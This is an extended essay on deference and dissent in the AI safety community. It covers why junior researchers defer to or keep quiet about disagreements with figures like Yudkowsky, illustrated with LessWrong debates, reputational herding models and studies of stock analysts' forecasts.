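*The problem of graceful deference*, a LessWrong post by TsviBT (2025), gives a first-hand account of holding a borrowed opinion. In about 2016, TsviBT was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, TsviBT would explain that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, which would eventually help researchers find ways to set an AI's values. TsviBT still considers this explanation true and useful, but now wishes the answer had been "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting".

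The original answer contained no false statements, but it would have misled anyone counting independent opinions, because they would have heard a worked-out argument from a capable researcher and counted one more judgement in favour of decision theory. TsviBT describes something similar among people who object to genetic engineering in human reproduction. TsviBT suspects that some of them oppose it because their society does, which can be quite sensible for someone who hasn't thought about it. But they feel awkward saying so, and instead offer one reason after another without being committed to any of them.

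According to TsviBT, this kind of deference let Yudkowsky's early priorities shape the whole group of people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. TsviBT calls this a "distributed correlated failure". Suppose each of ten researchers has a 20% chance of overlooking an important strategy. If they think independently, all ten will overlook it about once in ten million times, but if nine of them follow the tenth, all ten will overlook it one time in five. TsviBT thought people could avoid this by saying whom they were deferring to, without having to stop deferring. Others could then argue with that person instead of with what the post calls an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

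Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory on LessWrong since its early years, thought this let people off too lightly. The post had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, and Dai listed five reasons to doubt it:

- Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too.
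- He had thought that a small team could win the race even while taking the time to make its AI safe.
- He had expected faster progress than the problems allowed, including in decision theory, which remains unsolved about 16 years later.
- He had written so confidently that others deferred to him too much, and he hadn't explicitly pushed back.
- He had concentrated on takeover by misaligned AI and neglected other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

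Dai said these had looked like obvious mistakes at the time, and that he had written posts and comments arguing against them. He thought anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have studied these questions first. His fourth point seems to conflict with the warnings against deference that Garfinkel credited to Yudkowsky, but a writer can give such warnings and still sound so certain that readers defer.

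TsviBT answered that each of these questions would take at least a career to master, and that a young person just starting out couldn't do it. TsviBT had also told dozens of newcomers to defer less. TsviBT had meant the example to show that deferring had gone badly even though the group had picked the best person to follow. Dai replied that Yudkowsky might be very good at explaining the background to strategic questions and less good at choosing a strategy, much as Ngo and Garfinkel had separated originality from accuracy. TsviBT considered the quality of the background strong evidence of strategic skill. TsviBT accused Dai of inventing a disagreement and banned him from commenting on future posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", but later withdrew that description. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood the post, though he thought its wording had made that easy to do.

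Nobody knows what an early campaign against AGI would have achieved, so it is hard to say whether the group's choice of strategy was a failure. If it was, Dai's evidence suggests that it wasn't an information cascade in the strict sense. In a cascade, the evidence against the popular choice stays private, but Dai had published his objections on the site where Yudkowsky's admirers gathered. They could have read the objections and disagreed, or given them little weight. If so, admitting that they were following Yudkowsky would have helped only a little, because they also needed a reason to take his critics seriously.

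Dai asked why so few people had noticed the mistakes. He wondered whether the cause was Yudkowsky's confident style, a general tendency to think well of everything an admired person says, or TsviBT's past employment at an organisation that Yudkowsky founded and strongly influenced. TsviBT agreed that youth and the ordinary wish to conform to one's group had played a part, but rejected the suggestion about employment, saying that being paid had felt like a stronger obligation not to defer.

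## Why a junior researcher may keep a disagreement private

Some people wrote down their objections to Yudkowsky but showed nobody, unlike Wei Dai, who published his where Yudkowsky's admirers could read them. The best-documented case is that of a graduate student who explained, in a June 2022 comment on Paul Christiano's response to the list of lethalities, why he had kept his own response private.

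### The graduate student's private list

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) begins with 19 points of agreement. Christiano thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He also thinks people may not agree about the danger until it is already serious, and that no current plan for aligning AI is especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

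Christiano then lists his disagreements, mostly without supporting arguments. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, and to become useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. He repeatedly calls Yudkowsky overconfident. He thinks Yudkowsky judges the difficulty of alignment largely by his own experience of working on it, whereas society has put so little effort into the problem that nobody really knows how hard it is.

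One commenter wrote that he had privately made a similar list when Yudkowsky's post appeared. He counted eleven points that he and Christiano shared, and added three that he thought Christiano had left out:

- Many of Yudkowsky's arguments assume that the first superintelligent systems will plan using exotic decision theory, which the commenter thought unlikely.
- Companies may have to solve some alignment problems before they can sell their products, since nobody can use an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. Here he disagreed with Christiano as well.
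- Yudkowsky seemed to think that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem for themselves. The commenter knew of no other field like this, and pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently.

Two people had independently written down many of the same objections, but readers learned this only because the commenter mentioned his list after Christiano had posted.

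Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people worried about how others would receive a disagreement until Christiano had voiced it first. He thought something similar had happened on his own side, because the tone of AI safety discussion changed very quickly once he said openly that everyone was going to die. If people who disagreed with him were also holding back, he wanted them to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

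The commenter said he would try to give his true reasons, even if they didn't make him look good. He listed them in order of importance:

1. It would take a lot of effort to turn his notes into a proper post, and he had decided it wasn't worth it.
2. He had no name in the field, and feared readers would dismiss his opinions as "the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer". He was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, so he was being especially careful about his reputation.
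3. He expected someone more established to post a better rebuttal, as Christiano then did.
4. He was generally anxious about posting, because his ideas might be dumb or nobody might take them seriously.
5. He was angry. He thought Yudkowsky's list was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful, and worried that his reply would sound angrier than he would want on reflection. That could also have hurt his reputation.
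6. He was going to teach a course at Harvard on the kind of decision theory MIRI studies, and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He doubted that Yudkowsky would accept if he knew him as the unpleasant author of an angry list. He gave this about 1% of the weight and included it mainly because it was funny.

The student didn't blame readers for being suspicious of unknown authors. He wrote that LessWrong had a fair number of posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment, and that a very public debate was likely to attract more of them. A fair-minded reader with little time might therefore have skipped his post without objecting to its conclusions.

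### How other readers explained the silence

One commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader. The commenter said that when Yudkowsky writes a long, angry post about how nobody else can do original work and how tired he is of criticising their plans, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. The commenter thought that almost everyone except established figures like Christiano would conclude they should keep quiet, even if they had reasoned their way to what they believed was a solution.

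Another reader wanted to follow the subject as a layperson but said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because they expected a scornful reply, if not from Yudkowsky then from someone who had learned from his example. This reader thought the site had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity" and held Yudkowsky partly responsible. Yudkowsky had suggested that the student might be expecting pushback from other people as well as from him. Another commenter agreed, and thought Yudkowsky couldn't remove the fear entirely but could reduce it a lot by behaving differently.

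One commenter complained that people on LessWrong who disagree with Yudkowsky have to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing than people who agree with him. If they fall short, the commenter said, everybody gangs up to explain why they are wrong, so they hold back more of what they think. The commenter believed the same was true of disagreeing with any famous user.

If the commenter is right, readers can't judge the balance of opinion by counting posts. Suppose 100 people could argue for Yudkowsky and 100 against him, with equally good arguments on average. If the supporters post their best 40 arguments and the critics only their best 10, Yudkowsky seems to have four times as much support as opposition. But the critical posts will be better on average, so someone who reads all the posts carefully may come away with more doubts than someone who counts them.

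The complaint was a response to advice from another user, who said that when they caught themselves thinking about status while reading Yudkowsky, they set those thoughts aside. They treated him as a source of often interesting and sometimes true claims that they still had to judge for themselves, including any claim that everyone's ideas were awful.

After reading the complaint, the user agreed that people had bad incentives around disagreeing with Yudkowsky. The user blamed Yudkowsky's "condescension and rudeness", and also readers who start from the conclusion that he must be right and work backwards. The user had meant the advice only as a way to think independently. The student had already done that by examining Yudkowsky's claims, rejecting many of them and writing down why, but he still had reasons not to publish.

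One reader found Yudkowsky's bluntness reassuring. Because Yudkowsky plainly wasn't trying to look professional or impressive, this reader thought Yudkowsky would recognise a good plan even if it came from a nobody. Another user told him openly that his list had made alignment seem easier, because they had expected worse obstacles.

The thread shows that at least one capable person withheld substantial objections, partly to protect his reputation, and that several others recognised the feeling. It doesn't show how common this is, because people who had never been afraid to disagree had little reason to comment, and those who were still afraid probably didn't. The commenters quoted here described fears and unpleasant replies, but none described losing a job or a grant, and the student never found out what would have happened if he had posted first.

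### Why agreeing can make someone look able

A junior researcher may have reason to worry even if nobody wants to punish dissent. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model of investment decisions to show that managers who care about their reputations will sometimes copy other managers and ignore valuable information of their own, which is called reputational herding. In the information cascades described earlier, Bob copied Ann because she was probably right, but in reputational herding a manager may copy a colleague even when he thinks the colleague is wrong.

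In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Smart managers get useful information about the investment, while dumb ones get only noise. Employers watch both decisions, see whether the investment pays off, and judge how smart each manager is. The managers care only about that judgement.

Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they notice the same clues, while dumb managers make mistakes at random. Two managers who choose differently are therefore less likely to both be smart.

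Suppose Hanna's work points to a 5% chance of extinction this century, but a senior researcher has already said 95%. A funder wants to know whether Hanna is an able researcher. For simplicity, suppose able researchers all reach the same answer, right or wrong, and less able ones are equally likely to say 5% or 95%. Before hearing Hanna's estimate, the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the senior researcher is able and a 50% chance that Hanna is.

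If Hanna is able, there is a 90% chance that she will agree with the senior researcher. She will certainly agree if the senior researcher is able too, and will agree half the time if not. If Hanna is less able, there is a 50% chance that she will agree. The funder can therefore work out how likely she is to be able from what she says:

If she says 95%: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

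If she says 5%: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

Hanna looks much better to the funder if she hides her own result, even though the funder has nothing against her and no preference for high estimates. If the senior researcher had said 5% and Hanna's work had pointed to 95%, she would have the same reason to say 5%.

On many questions, a dissenter can hope that events will prove her right. Suppose Hanna and the senior researcher disagree about whether an AI will win a contest, and that able researchers all give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. The table shows the probability the funder assigns to Hanna being able.

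| Hanna's answer | Before the result | If the senior researcher was right | If the senior researcher was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| Disagreed | 17% | 5% | 38% |

Hanna's standing is higher if she and the senior researcher are both wrong than if she alone is right. In this example, able people make the same mistakes, so a shared mistake suggests ability. Being right alone would still raise her standing from 17% to 38%. With extinction estimates, she can't expect even this partial recovery, because no result will settle the matter in her favour during her career.

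Being right alone looks so bad here because able managers make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required some overlap in those mistakes, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that it usually doesn't. The earlier result depended on a special assumption about the investment's initial chance of success, which in the simplest version had to be exactly 50%. Even if that is true for the first manager, it can't be true for the second, who has already learned something from the first manager's choice. Without that assumption, the second manager may herd even if able managers make their mistakes independently, and in a long enough line of managers, someone will certainly start to herd.

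Hanna would still have a reason to agree, because able researchers are right more often and so agree with each other more often than chance. If able researchers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, agreeing with the senior researcher raises the funder's estimate of the probability that she is able from 50% to 56%, and disagreeing lowers it to 42%.

If the funder realises that every junior researcher repeats the senior estimate, they learn nothing when one of them agrees with it. Hanna then stays at 50% when she agrees, so copying the estimate gains her nothing. She may still copy it because she expects the funder to think less of her if she is the only one who disagrees.

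Concern for reputation doesn't always lead people to hide information, though. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe conditions in which a person investing her own money would copy the first decision, while a manager who cared only about looking smart would still act on his own information.

Like the funder, Hanna doesn't know whether she is able. If she accepts the funder's original assumptions, her private disagreement with the senior researcher should lead her to the same estimate the funder would reach on learning of it, only a 17% chance that she is able. The student's worry that his ideas might be dumb could have come from similar reasoning. So it can be hard for someone to tell whether they are deferring because the senior person probably knows better or keeping quiet to protect their reputation.

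The example leaves out Hanna's reasons. A funder who reads her work and finds it careful has much better evidence of her ability than whether she agrees with somebody else. Reputational herding should therefore be strongest when the people judging her are busy or can't follow the arguments, and weakest among colleagues who know her work well. The student's post would have contained at least fourteen specific objections, but he needed people to read it first.

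### When newcomers exaggerate instead

Newcomers who care about their reputations may also overstate how much they disagree. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too cautious and is unwilling to change his investments when he learns something new.

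Suppose everyone who has read the standard arguments starts with a 30% estimate of AI catastrophe this century. Leo, a newcomer, spends six months investigating. An excellent researcher would find enough evidence to move their estimate to either 10% or 70%, while a weaker one would move only to 25% or 40%. Other people can't easily check Leo's work, but they know that better researchers usually move further from the starting point, so if Leo's honest answer is 25%, he can look like a better researcher by saying 15%.

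People may come to expect this and discount newcomers' bold estimates. But if they assume everyone exaggerates, a newcomer who honestly says 25% will look weaker than he is, so he still has a reason to exaggerate.

Ten years later, Leo has repeated his 15% estimate in many talks and articles, but new evidence suggests 40% would be more reasonable. If he changes his estimate, people may conclude that his original research was poor, so he stays close to 15%. A veteran may repeat the same number for years only because changing it would be embarrassing.

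Yudkowsky's history only partly fits this pattern. He disowned his work from before 2003, which someone trying to protect a record of consistency would be unlikely to do. He also raised his estimate from about 50% to near-certainty, although this moved him further in the direction he was already known for.

The theory may also explain why the student feared seeming "self-impressed". If ambitious newcomers have a reason to exaggerate, sensible readers will be suspicious of any newcomer who strongly contradicts a famous person, even a sincere one.

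A newcomer may have more reason to copy senior researchers' views or to exaggerate his disagreement with them, depending partly on what the people judging him value. If they want sound judgement but can't assess it directly, they may compare his answer with those of people they already trust. They may be more impressed by disagreement if they want originality.

### Earning the right to disagree

In 1958 the social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a theory that helps explain why Christiano could publish objections that the student kept private. Hollander thought that group members build up "idiosyncrasy credit" by showing competence and meeting the group's expectations. They can later spend this credit by departing from those expectations. Someone who departs from them before earning enough credit risks losing the group's acceptance.

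By June 2022 Christiano had plenty of credit from his research and from debating Yudkowsky in public, while the student had almost none. The commenter described much the same difference when they suggested that the pressure to keep quiet affected nearly everyone except people like Christiano.

The funder in the earlier example would also treat the two critics differently, even without caring about the group's expectations. Under the earlier assumption, able researchers always agree. If the funder is already 95% sure that an established critic is able, and this critic contradicts the senior researcher, the funder has to decide whether to doubt the critic or the senior researcher.

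| Who disagrees with the senior researcher | Funder's confidence in the critic | Funder's confidence in the senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna | falls from 50% to 17% | falls from 80% to 67% |
| An established critic | falls from 95% to 79% | falls from 80% to 17% |

An objection from Hanna would mostly damage her own standing, while the same objection from the established critic would mostly damage the senior researcher's.

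On Hollander's theory, a newcomer should do good, uncontroversial work first and disagree later. But then other people may not hear an important objection for years. By then the newcomer may have publicly repeated the usual view so often that changing course would be embarrassing, as it was for Leo. Since people earn some of their credit by meeting the group's expectations, those with the most credit may also be those who disagree with the group least.

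### Stock analysts who made bold forecasts

Researchers can test whether junior forecasters are penalized for disagreeing by studying Wall Street security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerages. A large database records the analysts' forecasts and employers, and the companies later announce their actual earnings. Researchers can therefore compare analysts who were equally accurate but differed in how far their forecasts were from everyone else's.

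Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. With accuracy held equal, inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that differed from the consensus.

The inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to issue timely forecasts, and revised their forecasts more often. In a 1998 version of the study, which used time in the job as a rough measure of career concerns, older analysts were also more likely to publish before younger ones. A junior analyst can wait to see what others say first, much as the student waited for someone more established.

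These results fit reputational herding better than they fit the first part of Prendergast and Stole's theory, since the newcomers herded instead of exaggerating. They fit the second part better, since experienced analysts revised their forecasts less often, as they would if they were reluctant to change their minds. However, those analysts may also have had less to correct.

The master's dissertation *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015) extended the test to American forecasts made from 1983 to 2013 by roughly 18,500 analysts. It counted analysts as having lost their jobs if they submitted forecasts one year and none the next, as about 345 did each year. Some may have left for better jobs, though Marcelino thought this unlikely.

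Among analysts with equal accuracy and experience, bold and younger ones were still more likely to disappear from the records. Boldness increased this risk less for experienced analysts than for young ones. But the effect was smaller than Hong and colleagues had found, and it weakened after 2003, by which time American regulators had introduced stricter rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. The change may have had other causes, but it suggests that the penalty for boldness can change.

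Marcelino also looked at "all-stars", analysts whom investors had voted among the best in a yearly magazine poll. These analysts were less likely to lose their jobs after a weak performance. This fits Hollander's theory, in which people with a good reputation are allowed more mistakes. The study doesn't show that all-stars could also make bolder forecasts with less risk to their jobs, but Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, looked at who makes bold forecasts. They found that analysts were more likely to do so if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. Such analysts may be bold because their jobs are safer, or because they have better reasons to trust their own judgement.

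The direction of a disagreement can matter as much as its size. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000 to see who moved to a more or less prestigious employer.

| Type of analyst | Change in the chance of moving |
|---|---|
| Extremely inaccurate | 62% more likely to move down |
| Extremely accurate | 52% more likely to move up |
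| Often more optimistic than the consensus, with accuracy held equal | 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up |

Optimistic analysts therefore did well even though they disagreed with the consensus. Hong and Kubik think this was probably because hopeful forecasts helped brokerages promote shares and win business. They mention Jonathan Cohen, a technology analyst at Merrill Lynch who could not accept the numbers companies gave him. After he left, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow companies' optimistic projections. Merrill Lynch gave Blodget the coveted job of covering Microsoft even after the technology shares he had championed collapsed.

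Given Hong and Kubik's results, it is hard to say whether a low or a high catastrophe estimate would hurt a researcher's standing more in AI safety, because that depends on which answer her employer, funders and colleagues would like to hear. The consensus is also unclear. The leaders surveyed in 2026 disagreed so widely that a junior researcher could give almost any estimate and agree with some respected person, yet still be the only one in her office who holds that view.

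A researcher who gives an unusual extinction estimate may have more to fear than a bold analyst, who could be proved right within months when companies announced their earnings. But brokerages employed analysts partly for their forecasts, whereas an AI safety organisation may care much more about a researcher's experiments than about her estimate. Running the same test in AI safety would require dated estimates from many researchers, records of who later lost jobs or funding, and a measure of the quality of each person's work to take the place of forecast accuracy.

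### Which of the student's reasons were about status

The student's main reason for keeping his disagreement private was effort, and none of these theories is needed to explain that. Turning notes into a proper post takes time, even if everyone will welcome it. If he had better things to do, he did not stay silent because of a status cost.

Junior researchers may also leave a rebuttal to someone more established without being afraid to write it themselves. Suppose ten people each have a rebuttal to a famous post, and each would benefit equally from seeing any one of them published. Suppose also that the effort of writing one is a fifth as large as that benefit. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all ten act alike and nobody knows who else will write, the stable outcome is for each to keep quiet 84% of the time, which leaves a 17% chance that nobody writes anything. If only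 two people have a rebuttal, each keeps quiet 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody writes falls to 4%. A famous post could therefore go unanswered because many people disagree with it and each is waiting for the others.

Status may still have played some part in the student's decision to wait. If he thought Christiano would write a better rebuttal, it was sensible to leave the work to him. But if he thought readers would take the same rebuttal more seriously under Christiano's name, Christiano's advantage was credit in Hollander's sense.

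His fear of looking like a shallow newcomer was clearly about status. It fits reputational herding if readers would have thought less of him for contradicting Yudkowsky. But he also expected them to be suspicious of any unknown author, and they might have been just as quick to dismiss a long post from him supporting Yudkowsky. We can't tell how much of the risk to his status came from disagreeing without knowing whether LessWrong readers hold Yudkowsky's critics to a higher standard, as the commenter claimed.

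His general anxiety is harder to classify. He may have feared what others would think, or he may have doubted his own ideas because an experienced person disagreed with them. Such doubt would be closer to epistemic deference, and he might have felt it even if he could have posted anonymously.

When he worried about sounding angry, the danger was mostly his tone. In Hollander's terms, rudeness uses up credit, which he didn't yet have, and he could have avoided much of the harm by waiting until he was calmer. The possible loss of a guest lecture is the clearest status cost on the list because it was a specific opportunity that depended on one person's goodwill, but he gave it almost no weight.

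Counting every private disagreement as a sign of fear would therefore exaggerate the problem. But effort and status are related. Christiano described his post as rambling and gave few arguments for most of his disagreements, and people read it anyway. The student believed he would first have to turn his list into a proper post. If unknown critics have to write more carefully than famous ones to get the same hearing, some of the effort that put him off was due to his low status.

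## The expectation that every researcher has an inside view

The graduate student who kept his list private had at least studied the problem and reached his own conclusions, as people in AI safety often urge newcomers to do. Many rationalists and effective altruists expect a researcher to have an inside view on questions such as whether AI safety is worth working on.

This expectation could make disagreement easier or harder. If colleagues have told a newcomer to think for herself, they can hardly blame her for reaching a different answer from Yudkowsky or Christiano. But if they also want a complete model before they will listen, she may stay quiet for years and feel ashamed to admit that she is relying on someone else.

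### How the advice nearly drove Neel Nanda away

Neel Nanda began to take AI safety seriously in his last year as an undergraduate. In 2022, by then a researcher at Anthropic, he said people had told him to form an inside view and not simply work on whatever smarter people cared about. He took this to mean he had to determine for himself whether AI safety was a real problem, then work out which research directions were useful and choose the best one. He thought he had to finish this before he graduated, or he might take a job working on the wrong thing. He also believed it was "low-status" to work on something because smart people endorsed it.

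Forming an inside view seemed impossible to Nanda. Smart researchers contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong about something, and he would have to succeed where they had failed. He describes himself as anxious and bad at handling uncertainty. He came to dread the whole subject and almost gave up on entering the field. He could easily have gone into quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

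After graduating, Nanda realised he could try AI safety for a year or two and go back to finance if it didn't work out. He took three internships in a row, at research institutes in Oxford and Berkeley and at DeepMind, and asked the researchers he met how their work was supposed to help. He spoke to one at OpenAI who had started without clear inside views and had formed them gradually by doing research. Nanda then joined Anthropic to work with the researcher Chris Olah on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A few months later he still had big gaps where he was confused or deferring to others, but he didn't think they were holding him back much.

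Nanda also found part of the message liberating. Realising that he could disagree with impressive, high-status people was a big change for him. He reasoned that such people disagree with one another, so everyone has to disagree with some of them. He recommends questioning anything that might be wrong. He roughly estimates that nine times out of ten the other person will be right and you will learn something, and the tenth time they will have missed something.

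A reader who was organising a local group had felt the same pressure. The reader was new to the rationalist community, was surprised by how much people there stressed inside views, and began to feel like an impostor. It seemed "low-status" to lack an inside view on one's chosen causes, though the reader attributed some of this feeling to anxiety. At least one community builder in the discussion had started telling group members how important inside views were, so newcomers were probably hearing this advice from people who were unsure how to follow it themselves. Under another forum post, *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea*, a commenter described an "undercurrent" of belief that a really smart person should have their own carefully reasoned views on everything important. The commenter thought nobody has enough time for that and wanted to reassure people who felt bad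 about deferring.

These accounts show that the expectation can frighten people, but not how often it does. Both Nanda and the group organiser stayed, and both thought their temperament had made things worse. Anyone who gave up was unlikely to be reading and commenting on the forum.

### What an inside view is for

One of the four reasons Nanda gives for forming inside views is accuracy, since it is easy to defer to the wrong people. This reason mostly didn't convince him, because he doesn't find it hard to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and he can average the views of several of them. On biosecurity he happily defers to Gregory Lewis, who made the case for epistemic modesty.

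Another reason is that the community benefits. A newcomer may be wrong more often than the best researchers but make different mistakes, so she may notice something they have all missed. Nanda thought this benefit was real but worth at most 5% of his effort.

Nanda cared more about motivation and the quality of his research. He finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he says other people differ. A researcher also makes many small decisions every day, and making them well takes a good sense of what matters. Nanda absorbed much of this sense from Olah and considers it one of the main things a mentor provides. He points out that this sense is separate from whether the research will prevent a catastrophe, since a pure mathematician needs good intuitions too.

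He ranked motivation first, followed by research quality and impact equally, with the benefit to the community far behind. By "impact" he seems to mean having accurate beliefs. On this ranking, a researcher needs an inside view about her own project much more than she needs one about extinction. Someone who studies the internal workings of neural networks could do excellent research while taking her catastrophe estimate entirely from other people.

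Nanda illustrates the value of an inside view to research with an imaginary field of ten good researchers who each believe a different theory. All things considered, he should give each theory a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks he would achieve far more by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting their views and working on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is correct.

He doesn't explain why. A newcomer gains by committing to one of the ten theories only because research takes preparation. On average, she spends a tenth of her year on the right theory whether she divides her time equally among all ten or picks one at random. But suppose it takes six months to learn a theory well enough to add anything to it. If she divides her year, she adds nothing to any of them, whereas committing to one gives her a 10% chance of doing six months of useful work on the right theory.

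The field also gains if different people commit to different theories. If ten newcomers each pick at random from ten researchers' competing theories, one of which is right, there is a 65% chance that at least one newcomer picks the right one. If all ten follow the most famous researcher, who is no more likely to be right than the other nine, the chance is 10%.

But committing to a theory in order to work on it doesn't make it more likely to be true. If the newcomer chose a theory whose author gives a 90% chance of extinction, she should tell people she is working from that assumption. Her own estimate should still be close to the average of all ten researchers' estimates, adjusted for whatever she has learned. After a year of thinking in the theory's terms, she may find it hard to keep her own estimate separate from the author's.

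One reader thought Nanda undervalued the benefit to the community. The reader believed that the arguments for the long-term importance of AI safety had been rather poorly developed two years earlier, and had improved a lot because many more people had published their inside views. Nanda answered that the total benefit might be large but had to be divided among everyone who had tried. He thought a few people probably produced most of it, and that the people most willing to stop trying were the least likely to be among those few. Neither was confident by the end. If Nanda is right, the community loses little by excusing people who find the exercise miserable. But his own case fits this argument poorly, because he nearly quit over the exercise and went on to become a researcher with views of his own.

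Some people think the community should encourage more deference. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that effective altruists do this less than they used to but probably still too much. The commenter often saw critics attack long-standing practices without asking whether others had already considered the objection at length. When someone asked for examples, the commenter could offer only general patterns, because whether a person deferred too little depends on who was right.

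### Deference presented as an independent view

Cotton-Barratt described in his guide how deference can be hidden. A senior person may like it when others independently reach the same position, since that is evidence of good judgement. Junior people then have an incentive to adopt the position "as their own view". This incentive grows stronger the more a community admires inside views.

Hanna's agreement with the senior researcher impressed the funder in the earlier example only because she seemed to have reached the answer herself. If she had said she was deferring, she would have gained nothing. She therefore does best by copying the answer without saying where she got it, which also makes the senior researcher's opinion look better supported than it is.

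People can claim an inside view they don't have without meaning to deceive anyone. Clarke suggested that some respondents to the survey on AI timelines may have answered "myself" because it is "cool" to say one has an inside view. Another person replied that even in an anonymous survey, respondents might avoid admitting to themselves that they had none.

Deferring and thinking for yourself are also hard to separate. Nanda started with the simple belief that AI seemed frightening because intelligence matters and smart people were worried. Later he could explain how training a neural network might leave it with goals nobody intended and a reason to seek power. But he was still taking several steps on trust, such as that AGI will arrive and that it will be built from neural networks. He regards gradually filling in such steps as normal progress. A listener who heard only the later explanation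 could easily think he had checked all of it.

A commenter in another discussion defended the community on this point. In the commenter's experience, graduate students and law students say "I think X" without explaining why, whereas effective altruists are expected to give evidence and so are more likely to mention that they are deferring. Someone else replied that effective altruists might still defer too much by the standards they claim to follow. Both could be right, because when people are expected to give reasons, one person may name the expert she is relying on while another memorises the expert's arguments.

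### Marking the steps taken on trust

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, tried to describe a better attitude two years before Nanda's account. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Buck, 2020), he recalls being convinced almost at once by a short argument that superintelligence would matter enormously and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. He later saw that the argument had hidden assumptions, for instance that no other drastic technology would arrive first and that people could do useful safety work before they knew how AGI would be built. Ten years later he still accepted the conclusion, but thought he should have noticed that he had only a sketch of an argument.

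Shlegeris borrows an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry", and the program will accept the step for now and check the rest. Shlegeris recommends doing something similar with beliefs. A person can write down "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" and go on believing it, now knowing what kind of news should change her mind. He adds that on real-world questions he usually prefers weighing many small arguments to relying on one long chain of reasoning.

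Hanna could use this method on her 25% estimate. Suppose she gets it by multiplying a 50% chance that someone builds an AI capable of wiping out humanity this century by a 50% chance that such an AI would do so. She took the first figure from a forecaster and the second from a senior safety researcher, so she marks both steps "sorry". She then researches how to detect dangerous behaviour and concludes that the second figure should be 25%, which lowers her estimate to 12.5%. She can publish her argument about detection and say that she hasn't checked the forecast. A reader who puts the first figure at 90% can multiply it by her 25% to get 22.5%.

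If Hanna's colleagues demanded an inside view of the whole question, she would have to become a forecaster before she could tell them what she had learned about detection. Shlegeris wanted people to be free to act on arguments they hadn't fully verified, and to say they were confused about one step without anyone treating it as "an act of rebellion" against the conclusion. Someone who changes her mind about a small question shouldn't have to say immediately how that affects the large one.

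He worried about two unhealthy cultures. In one, people are embarrassed to say they don't follow the arguments for accepted beliefs, so weak beliefs survive and careful newcomers notice and leave. In the other, people look down on anyone who believes something because they trust its source, and on jobs that don't involve thinking about the whole picture. He wanted people in operations to feel secure without a model of the whole field, but he expected more of researchers. He once asked an AI safety researcher how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

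Shlegeris had the impression that students were becoming less independent. In 2015, he and his friends in Stanford's effective altruism group were generally sceptical of what the movement's organisations believed. The student groups he met in 2020 seemed less sceptical. He thought this was partly because the movement now presented a more uniform view, whereas in 2015 people disagreed so much that his friends were constantly reminded that some of them had to be wrong.

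Ngo objected to Shlegeris's remark that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in the effective altruism movement. Ngo said that long-standing members will have worse opinions on any question the movement gets systematically wrong, and that nobody inside will notice because they share the mistake. He also found it odd to discuss deference only to other effective altruists. A newcomer who builds an inside view entirely from the field's own arguments can inherit the same mistakes.

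### Deferring for three years or thinking independently from the start

Researchers disagree about when a newcomer should begin to trust her own judgement. Toby Shevlane advised early-career researchers to follow a "lean startup" approach. Just as a lean startup tries out product ideas on customers before investing much in them, a young researcher can try out project ideas on senior people to see which ones interest them.

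In the discussion that followed, a participant who had written a career FAQ for alignment researchers strongly supported this. The participant thought that more than 95% of students starting a PhD in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad research ideas, and that the figure is probably above 80% even among those who turn out to be the best. Beginners don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack intuitions that come only from practice, and cleverness rarely makes up for this. The participant advised beginners to defer to experts for about three years and then trust their own intuitions. The participant had very rarely seen a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but had seen it more often from the fourth year on.

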